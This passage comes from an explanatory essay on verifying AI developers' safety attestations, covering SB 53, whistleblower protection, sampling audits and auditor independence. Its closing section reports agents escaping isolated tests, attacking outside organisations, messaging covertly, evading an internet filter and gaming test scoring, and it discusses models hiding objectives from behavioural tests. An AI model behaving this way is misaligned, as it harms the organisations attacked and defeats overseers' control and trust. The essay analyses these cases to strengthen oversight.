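The law leaves this mostly to the companies. SB 53 requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they review risk assessments when deciding on a release, and what internal governance ensures that they follow their own procedures, according to a bill analysis by California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). A developer could comply by writing that the chief executive makes every decision. The EU's Code of Practice goes further. Kodama and Chen note that its signatories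 must keep risk managers independent, give them incentives to estimate risk correctly, and let staff challenge decisions about risk.

At the invented developer, the release system won't accept a build without the chief safety officer's approval, so the chief executive can't ignore a refusal. The chief executive could still replace the chief safety officer with someone more agreeable, or tell an administrator to change who has access to the system. The company therefore requires the board's consent for either step.

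### Changing the rule

A company can also avoid needing staff to sign a false statement by changing the commitment they attest to. Anthropic changed a central commitment, and explained why, in the version of its scaling policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that month that, under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause because it lacked adequate safeguards if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors.

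According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's reasons were that pausing alone would hurt the company a great deal for little public benefit, and that the prospect of having to pause discouraged honest risk reports. Critics could reply that any company under pressure can make this argument about any promise that has become hard to keep.

A rule change looks more like evasion if the company makes it quietly, just before a release that would have broken the old rule. The 2026 rewrite was public and general, and Anthropic explained it at length. Nothing in that explanation shows that the old policy would have blocked a particular model's release. Even so, an employee could truthfully have signed "we follow our scaling policy" in both January and March, and a reader who saw only the two signatures wouldn't have known that the policy no longer contained the same promise.

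An earlier change is harder to judge. In May 2025, about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, Anthropic amended the ASL-3 security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. Staff had disagreed about whether the standard covered such people, so the amendment may have clarified what many already understood. But it also made "we meet the standard" much easier to sign at a convenient moment, and the timing is consistent with both explanations.

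In California, a large developer that materially modifies its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A company could therefore weaken a rule, release a model two days later and wait until nearly a month after the release to explain the change.

One more question on the attestation can close much of this gap. For a year after any change to the commitment, the invented developer asks its signers whether the release would also have complied with the previous version. If the head of product raises the limit from 12 to 15, the engineer writes, "There were 14 useful answers, which meets the limit of 15 set on 11 May but would have failed the earlier limit of 12." The company can still defend the new limit, but it cannot hide that the release depended on it.

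### When OpenAI held back a model

Management doesn't always override bad results. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal safety tests in which the model didn't reliably stay within what it was authorised to do.

This is evidence that an internal test can still stop a commercially important release, even at a company whose framework leaves the decision to its leadership. It is weaker evidence about signatures, because the news report doesn't establish that anyone refused to sign anything or that any executive wanted to release the model. OpenAI had also had several embarrassing incidents with its agents that summer, so releasing a model that exceeded its authority would have been unusually risky for the company. A bad result for a model that executives expected to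 release without embarrassment would be a better test of its procedures.

### Protecting the signer's answer

A contract can give signers the right to refuse, but Feng and colleagues' findings suggest that such a right may not protect a finance chief from a determined chief executive. Signers also have to recognise that they are being pressed, and many of the finance chiefs who received a polite request apparently didn't. The invented developer therefore has its engineers submit their results to the chief safety officer before any manager in the product team sees them. A manager can still ask for a change afterwards, but not without the chief safety officer noticing.

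Banning substitute signers would have kept McDonald's refusal on record. A manager could still get around such a ban by moving an engineer who seems likely to refuse to another project in the week before she is due to sign. To prevent this, the company fixes the list of owners when testing begins, and the chief safety officer must approve any change and record the reason. A manager who thinks an engineer is wrong can ask a second evaluator for an opinion, which is filed beside the first and doesn't replace it.

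Written records of directives would settle disputes that otherwise depend on memory. McDonald told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that Thiokol "was directed to reassess all the data" because its recommendation was unacceptable. Mulloy denied that NASA had directed this and said Thiokol had asked for time to confer. During the hearings, there was a call for a process that would "require people to take stands and you should have a record of it", according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*.

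If managers have to record every conversation about a test, they may stop having useful ones. A manager who spots a real scoring error should be able to point it out. The invented developer requires a record only when somebody requests or orders a change to a result, a limit, an exception or the choice of signer. If the request or order comes by telephone, the engineer writes it down and sends the manager a copy. The record may make it easier for her to blame the manager, as the participants in Mayhew and Murphy's experiment blamed their boss. But it also gives the manager more to lose from asking, and the company makes clear that an instruction is no defence for a signer who knew her statement was false.

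Having the signer report directly to the board would reduce a superior's control over her career. In the Foster School of Business's *Who Cooks the Books?*, a researcher from the study of finance chiefs said that some companies have the finance chief report directly to the audit committee, though he called this difficult in practice. At an AI developer, the directors could appoint the chief safety officer, set her pay and decide whether she stays. This works only if they are independent of the chief executive and will read a technical objection. They should receive the original statements, because whoever summarizes them may describe a dispute as resolved, as Lucas's colleagues did at NASA.

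### Whistleblower protection under SB 53

If all of this fails, the engineer may need to tell someone outside the company. After McDonald testified about the launch, his employer demoted him, according to the Online Archive of California, and he got his job back only because Congress intervened. Few evaluators could count on Congress to intervene for them.

SB 53 protects "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer can't retaliate against them for a report if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law that SB 53 created. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the authority to investigate. A large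 developer must also provide an anonymous internal channel and tell whoever made a report, every month, what it is doing about it.

An older law, Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects other employees in California, and Kodama and Chen explain that it also applies here. It forbids retaliation against anyone who reports what they reasonably believe to be a violation of a state or federal statute. Because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, a lawyer or product manager who reports a breach of the framework should be covered. The section also protects people who refuse to take part in an activity that would violate a statute, which is probably the closest thing in California law to a right to refuse to sign a false attestation.

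The protection depends on how the superior intervened. If the head of product orders the engineer to write 11 instead of 14, the company is about to break its framework and perhaps to make a misleading public statement, so the engineer has a strong case. If the head of product raises the limit to 15 first, the company may not be violating anything. The engineer would then have to show reasonable cause to believe that the danger itself was specific and substantial. Vague commitments also weaken her position, because it is hard to identify a breach of a promise to reduce risks "sufficiently".

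Some people have no protection under SB 53. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the legislature removed contractors from the bill before passing it. Yet a developer may well use contractors to test its models or search for ways around its safeguards. The rules that Kodama and Chen describe protect employees based in California, so an evaluator in London or New York would need to rely on other laws. SB 53's list of recipients also does not include journalists or the public.

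European rules fill part of the gap. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice promise not to retaliate against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks. Retaliation here includes demotion, negative evaluations and a hostile working environment. Since August 2026, the EU's Whistleblowing Directive has also given enforceable protection to employees whose contracts are governed by EU law.

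The invented developer has two contractors on its testing team and an evaluator in London. It writes SB 53's protections into all three contracts, including the right to report to California's attorney general. It also lets anyone who declines to sign have the directors' committee review her next pay decision, a protection that SB 53 lacks. The committee will see whether her bonus fell, but it may struggle to tell whether her refusal was the reason.

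## Checking what was signed

So far only the invented developer's own managers have checked its statements, and they all have a stake in the launch. The directors' committee now hires an outside reviewer to examine whether the company followed its framework, which is called a compliance review. She starts a month after the launch, with access to the company's logs, the statements for all 40 commitments, and the statement by all 25 people that they knew of no unlisted departure.

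### What the signatures are worth on their own

The reviewer first considers the statement that everyone signed. All the figures in this example are invented. Before seeing any signatures, she thinks it 80 percent likely that the company complied, apart from the exceptions it listed. If it did, everyone signs. If it didn't, 90 percent of the people who know about the breach would sign anyway. She looks at the signatures of people who worked closely enough on the release to have known. After n signatures, the chance that the company complied is

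0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2 × q^n)

where q is the chance that someone signs after a breach. With q at 0.9, one signature raises her confidence from 80 to about 82 percent, and five raise it to about 87 percent. If only half of the staff would sign falsely, five signatures raise it to about 99 percent.

The results for five signatures assume that each person decides independently. Suppose instead that after a breach, the head of product has an 85 percent chance of telling the whole group to sign, and everyone obeys if she does. If she doesn't, each person has a one in three chance of signing anyway. Any one person still signs after a breach 90 percent of the time, so a single signature is as strong evidence as before. But five signatures now raise the reviewer's confidence to only 82.5 percent, compared with 81.6 percent for one, and a hundred would add almost nothing.

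| What staff do after a breach | Confidence after one signature | After five |
|---|---|---|
| 90% sign, each deciding alone | 82% | 87% |
| 90% sign, mostly because one manager tells them all to | 82% | 82% |
| 50% sign, each deciding alone | 89% | 99% |

Shared evidence weakens a set of signatures, as shared pressure does. If five people signed after reading the same mistaken summary, their signatures are little better evidence than one. The reviewer therefore finds out how the company collected the signatures. She reads the request email, notes who sent it, and asks what each person had read before signing. She also looks for warning signs, such as a dozen forms signed within minutes.

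### Refusals and exceptions

Staff sometimes refuse to sign because they are cautious or have misread the form, so a single refusal does not prove a breach. Suppose a reviewer is 80 percent confident that a company is compliant, and that 2 percent of staff refuse at a compliant company and 10 percent refuse after a breach. One refusal lowers her confidence to 44 percent, whereas one signature raises it only to 81 percent, so she should look at the refusals first.

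The invented developer keeps each refusal on file with the person's reason. The reviewer compares the names on the forms with the list of owners that the company fixed when testing began, in case a manager replaced someone who was likely to refuse. She asks anyone who refused to sign about what they had seen, then looks for the same evidence herself. That person may be wrong, perhaps because they applied a limit from an old version of the framework.

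Exceptions take more work to check because the most important one may be missing from the list. The reviewer looks for missing exceptions in records that staff made for other purposes, such as bug reports, requests for late changes and messages asking a manager to approve a shortcut. If an engineer asked on 6 May for permission to skip a test, the reviewer checks whether the skipped test is on the list. However, Homewood and colleagues point out that staff who expect a reviewer to read their messages may move sensitive discussions elsewhere.

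The company might refuse to show the reviewer a record. Brundage and colleagues say that auditors should draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as existing audit standards provide, and that there should be a fair way to settle disputes. Some refusals would be reasonable, because the 600 dangerous requests behind commitment 17, and especially any useful answers, could help someone make a weapon. But the company could let her read them in a locked room on its premises.

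### Tracing a statement to the records

Auditors call a signed statement of this kind a "written representation". Homewood and colleagues group it with organisation charts and board minutes, which describe how a company intends to govern itself. Such sources are easy to collect and reveal few secrets, but a review limited to them gives little assurance that staff did what the documents describe. System logs and direct tests are much better evidence, but they are also among a company's most confidential material.

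To check the engineer's statement on commitment 17, the reviewer could work in four steps:

1. She starts from the statement and looks for the matching entries in the server log.
2. She then starts from the log, lists every run that used the same 600 requests, and checks that the statement mentions each one.
3. She finds out who could have edited the log and compares it with records outside the engineer's control, such as the cloud supplier's bill for computing time.
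4. She repeats some or all of the test.

Checking the runs listed in the statement can show that one never took place, but it can't reveal a run that the engineer left out. A reviewer in a hurry is likely to skip the search for omitted runs, because the statement gives her a convenient list of things to confirm.

A reviewer who repeats the test may get a different count, because a model can answer the same request differently each time. The engineer counted 9 useful answers, and the limit was 12. If each request has a 1.5 percent chance of producing a useful answer, a repeat has about a 12 percent chance of producing 13 or more. A count of 13 would be a reason to test further, but it wouldn't show that the engineer had lied about her count. To find out whether she had, the reviewer needs the original answers and scoring sheet.

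### How many statements to test

The reviewer can't check all 40 commitments this thoroughly, so she tests a sample. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the company breached 4 of the 40 and she picks 10 at random. She misses every breach only if all four are among the 30 commitments she leaves out:

30/40 × 29/39 × 28/38 × 27/37 ≈ 0.30

She therefore has about a 70 percent chance of finding at least one breach. Her chance is much lower if there is only one to find.

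| Commitments tested | Chance of finding at least one of 4 breaches | Chance of finding a single breach |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70% | 25% |
| 20 | 95% | 50% |
| 30 | 99.8% | 75% |

These figures assume that she recognises every breach in her sample. If she recognises only half of them, because the logs are incomplete or the commitment is vague, her chance of finding at least one of the four breaches with a sample of 10 falls to 42 percent.

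A sample large enough to reassure a board can still be a weak deterrent for each signer. The directors care about the 70 percent figure, but an engineer deciding whether to lie about one commitment cares about the 25 percent chance that the reviewer will pick hers. If the other figures in the earlier deterrence calculation keep their initial values, a 25 percent chance of detection would require a penalty of more than $20 million.

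A clean sample is still evidence of compliance. If the reviewer starts out 80 percent confident that the company complied, and expects a non-compliant company to have four breaches, finding none in 10 tests raises her confidence to about 93 percent. Five independent signatures raised it to only 87 percent when 90 percent of staff would sign falsely, but to 99 percent when half would. A company with honest signers could learn more from their signatures than from a small sample, but it needs some checks to learn whether its signers are honest.

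The reviewer could pick five commitments where she expects trouble, for example because the team finished late or the result was close to the limit, and draw the other five at random. If she picked only suspicious ones, staff would soon learn which statements she never checks. She announces her choices only after the company has handed over all 40 statements.

### Questioning signers alone

The reviewer interviews the engineer and the two other testers separately, before they can compare their answers. She asks each of them how many times the team ran the 600 requests, what happened on 9 May, whether anyone suggested changing a score, and what they would have added to the statement with more space on the form. If two people remember two runs and the other remembers three, that person may have a poor memory, so the reviewer checks the log again before accusing anyone.

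Homewood and colleagues write that employees may hold back because they fear retaliation, believe speaking up won't change anything, are attached to a high salary, or think their confidentiality agreements cover the reviewer's questions. They also cite research in which people who shared a reward behaved dishonestly as a group, and suggest that a model release or a rise in the company's value could be such a reward. But employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they haven't reported to senior management. The paper recommends private interviews that employees can trust to be anonymous, and a clear explanation of what the confidentiality agreements allow.

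*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more elaborate system to help governments check each other's compliance with an AI treaty. Developers would send relevant staff on regular visits to a nearby building that the inspectors control. The visits would be compulsory and equally long, so nobody could tell from them who had reported a violation. During a visit, an employee could read her employer's declarations about her own work and tell the inspectors whether they match what she knows. Representatives of both sides would supervise, but neither side could see her screen.

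The reviewer can borrow the idea of showing employees what their employer declared, though a company review hardly needs a secure building. The reviewer gives the engineer the chief safety officer's final list and the company's public report on the model, and asks whether they describe the test the engineer ran. The engineer would notice at once if someone had shortened her exception about languages to "testing substantially complete".

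Experts disagree about how far to rely on this kind of testimony. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider interviews and whistleblower programmes likely to be effective, with strong precedent and a wide range of uses. Baker and colleagues say the effectiveness of these methods is unclear, because it depends on how many people know about a violation, how loyal they are and how well they lie. A developer could tell only a few trusted employees about a violation.

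Both views may be right, for violations of different sizes. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini. Hiding an entire training project from inspectors would require many people to stay silent, whereas perhaps three people would know that someone skipped one test. Baker and colleagues add that there will be fewer human witnesses as AI systems take over more of the work. There may be nobody to interview about a test that an AI agent ran overnight.

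Small teams also make it hard to protect a source. If only three people knew about a third run, the head of product can guess who mentioned it even if the reviewer withholds the name. The reviewer should use what she hears in the interview to find a record of the run, and cite only the record in her report. SB 53 forbids retaliation against some of these employees, but they are safer if nobody can identify them as the source.

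### How deep should the audit go?

Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" for audits of leading developers. The levels differ partly in how much the auditor relies on statements from the company's staff. The paper's cost estimates are loose and date from January 2026.

| Level | Use of staff testimony | What the audit can still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The auditor takes signed statements largely at face value and interviews a few key staff | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
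| 2 | Company documents guide the work, but conclusions rest mainly on direct evidence, such as repeated tests | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3 | The auditor can interview all relevant staff and read internal messages about safety | Deception that involves tampering with the monitoring systems or several parties colluding | Several million dollars a year |
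| 4 | Inspectors interview staff at short notice, and whistleblowers can earn rewards | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The paper describes the first level as the peak of current practice, recommends the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, and says the third and fourth are not yet feasible.

A well-written attestation is probably most useful at the second level. At the first, an auditor who has no access to the logs can't do much with the engineer's dates and build numbers. At the second, those details save her days of searching. By the fourth, the auditor assumes the company may be trying to deceive her, so she has to collect the same facts herself.

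A thorough check of one release can still mislead an auditor who generalises from it. Brundage and colleagues warn that a developer usually runs many systems at once, including research models, partner previews and customer-specific versions. The company may control its main product well and an internal tool poorly. The reviewer should therefore ask the invented developer to list every version in use before she concludes from 40 accurate statements about one model that the company followed its framework.

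### Who pays and licenses the reviewer?

The invented developer's directors chose the reviewer and pay her fee, so she has a reason to please them if she wants to work for them again. Some lawmakers are writing a similar arrangement into law. The FRONTIER Act would make the largest developers hire licensed verification bodies. Connecticut has created a pilot programme in which the state may approve up to five such bodies, whose certificates would help a company in court but not fully protect it.

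The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has argued for this model, which she calls "regulatory markets". Governments would license private regulators and hold them to account, and developers would have to buy oversight from one of them. Supporters argue that private verifiers understand the technology better than a government agency can, and that competition keeps their standards up to date. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that when developers choose and pay the verifier, its financial interests may conflict with high standards. Verifiers may compete for customers by being lenient.

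Auditors need a good reputation, which limits how lenient they can be. But Homewood and colleagues note that a small audit firm may depend heavily on one large client. Independence rules in other industries often treat a client as too important once it provides 10 or 15 percent of a firm's fees. Brundage and colleagues doubt that AI auditors could stay below that threshold, because there are so few leading developers. Many people with the right expertise own shares in the companies they would have to examine. The paper suggests barring lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit and requiring everyone else on the team to disclose theirs.

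AI Frontiers would instead require developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer that misjudged a developer's safety would lose its own money, so it would want an accurate review. But an insurer's losses normally stop at the policy limit. With a limit of $1 billion, a disaster that caused $100 billion of damage would cost the insurer no more than one that caused $1 billion, so the insurer has little reason to pay for extra checks against the larger disaster. Insurers also need reliable information to set prices. Brundage and colleagues expect audits to supply it, so someone other than insurers may have to pay for the first audits.

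A fund run by a regulator, a levy on the industry or the businesses that use the models could also pay for the checks, but there is little evidence about which would work. *Truth-telling by third-party auditors and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) is one of the few relevant studies. It describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where auditors whom factories chose and paid tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. The researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution. Because the researchers made all these changes together, the experiment can't show how much the source of payment mattered. Measuring smoke from a chimney is also far more standardised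 than judging an AI safety test.

Whoever pays, someone has to decide who is qualified. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the White House Accord calls for outside assessments without defining who may carry them out, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Her firm sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but her example of a conflict is still useful for attestations. There is reason to doubt an assessor's judgement of controls it helped a company design, and the same applies to a law firm that drafts the staff's statements and later reviews them.

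Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It would be modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. They also suggest that lead auditors sign their findings, since signatures have improved results in financial auditing.

The invented developer can't create such a body. Instead, it contracts to pay the reviewer a fixed fee for three years whatever she finds, and lets her choose the sample and report directly to the directors. This removes the threat of dismissal for a bad report, though by the third year she'll be thinking about renewal.

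### Models that reached outside their tests

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic discovered that their models had attacked real organisations during safety tests. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). A malicious software package from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on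 15 systems.

If an engineer at either company had signed the statement "the test environment is isolated from outside systems" before testing began, it would have been false. To judge whether she had lied, been careless or made an honest mistake, a reviewer would have to establish what she could have known at the time. Narrower statements make this easier, as these invented examples show.

| Statement before the test | Could the signer have known? |
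|---|---|
| "On 2 July I tried to reach three outside addresses from inside the test environment, and all three attempts failed." | Yes, because she made the attempts herself |
| "The environment has no working connection to the internet." | Partly. She could check every route she knew of, and might find a wrong setting this way |
| "The agents cannot send one another messages." | Partly. She could test the obvious channels, but the agents might find another |
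| "No agent will attack an outside system." | No, because it is a prediction |

Anthropic's tests were misconfigured, and somebody might have found the fault by checking the settings or trying to connect to the internet from inside the test environment. If an engineer had signed a statement that she had done this when she hadn't, she would have been lying, even if the settings later turned out to be correct. If she had checked properly but missed an unusual route to the internet, she would have been honestly mistaken.

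On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a filter on the internet's address system and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). An engineer who had signed "the agent cannot reach the internet" would have been wrong, even though the similar statement "the filter is switched on" could have been true.

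The date of a signature matters as well. The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). A hypothetical manager who signed the statement "none of our agents has attacked an outside system" on 14 July would probably be making an honest mistake. On 17 July, a careful manager who had heard about the attack and knew that a hacking test had been running at the same time would check the outgoing traffic records before signing. A manager who signed on 21 July after seeing OpenAI's finding would be lying. The published dates don't establish what any actual employee knew.

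A reviewer who already knows about the attack will find it hard to imagine not suspecting one. Before asking whether the signer should have known, the reviewer should therefore reconstruct what information the signer had when she signed, including the messages she had opened and the warnings colleagues had given her. The reviewer should also ask what the signer did after learning the truth. Someone who corrects her statement the same afternoon probably made an honest mistake, although a liar who expects to be caught might do the same.

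A signed test score can also be accurately reported but misleading. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked. An agent that knows how a test is scored may get a score that doesn't reflect its real abilities. An engineer who copied that score into her statement would be reporting it truthfully, and a reviewer who checked it against the log would find that they matched.

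Concealment by a model would be harder still to detect. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that a model which hides an aim during testing produces the same record as a model without that aim. Behavioural tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability but can't establish that it has no hidden objective. An engineer could run every test honestly, sign that "the model has no hidden objectives" and be wrong, and no interview or server log would reveal the mistake.

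Seth and Sankarapu want reviewers to examine the model's internal activity too. They cite an experiment in which simple detectors trained on that activity caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive answers, while wrongly flagging 1 percent of honest ones. If only one answer in a thousand were deceptive, though, about nine in ten flags would be false alarms. Outside reviewers rarely get the model access this method requires. Until they do, the engineer should sign only that "we saw no sign of a hidden objective in the tests listed here", and the reviewer should object if anyone shortens that statement.
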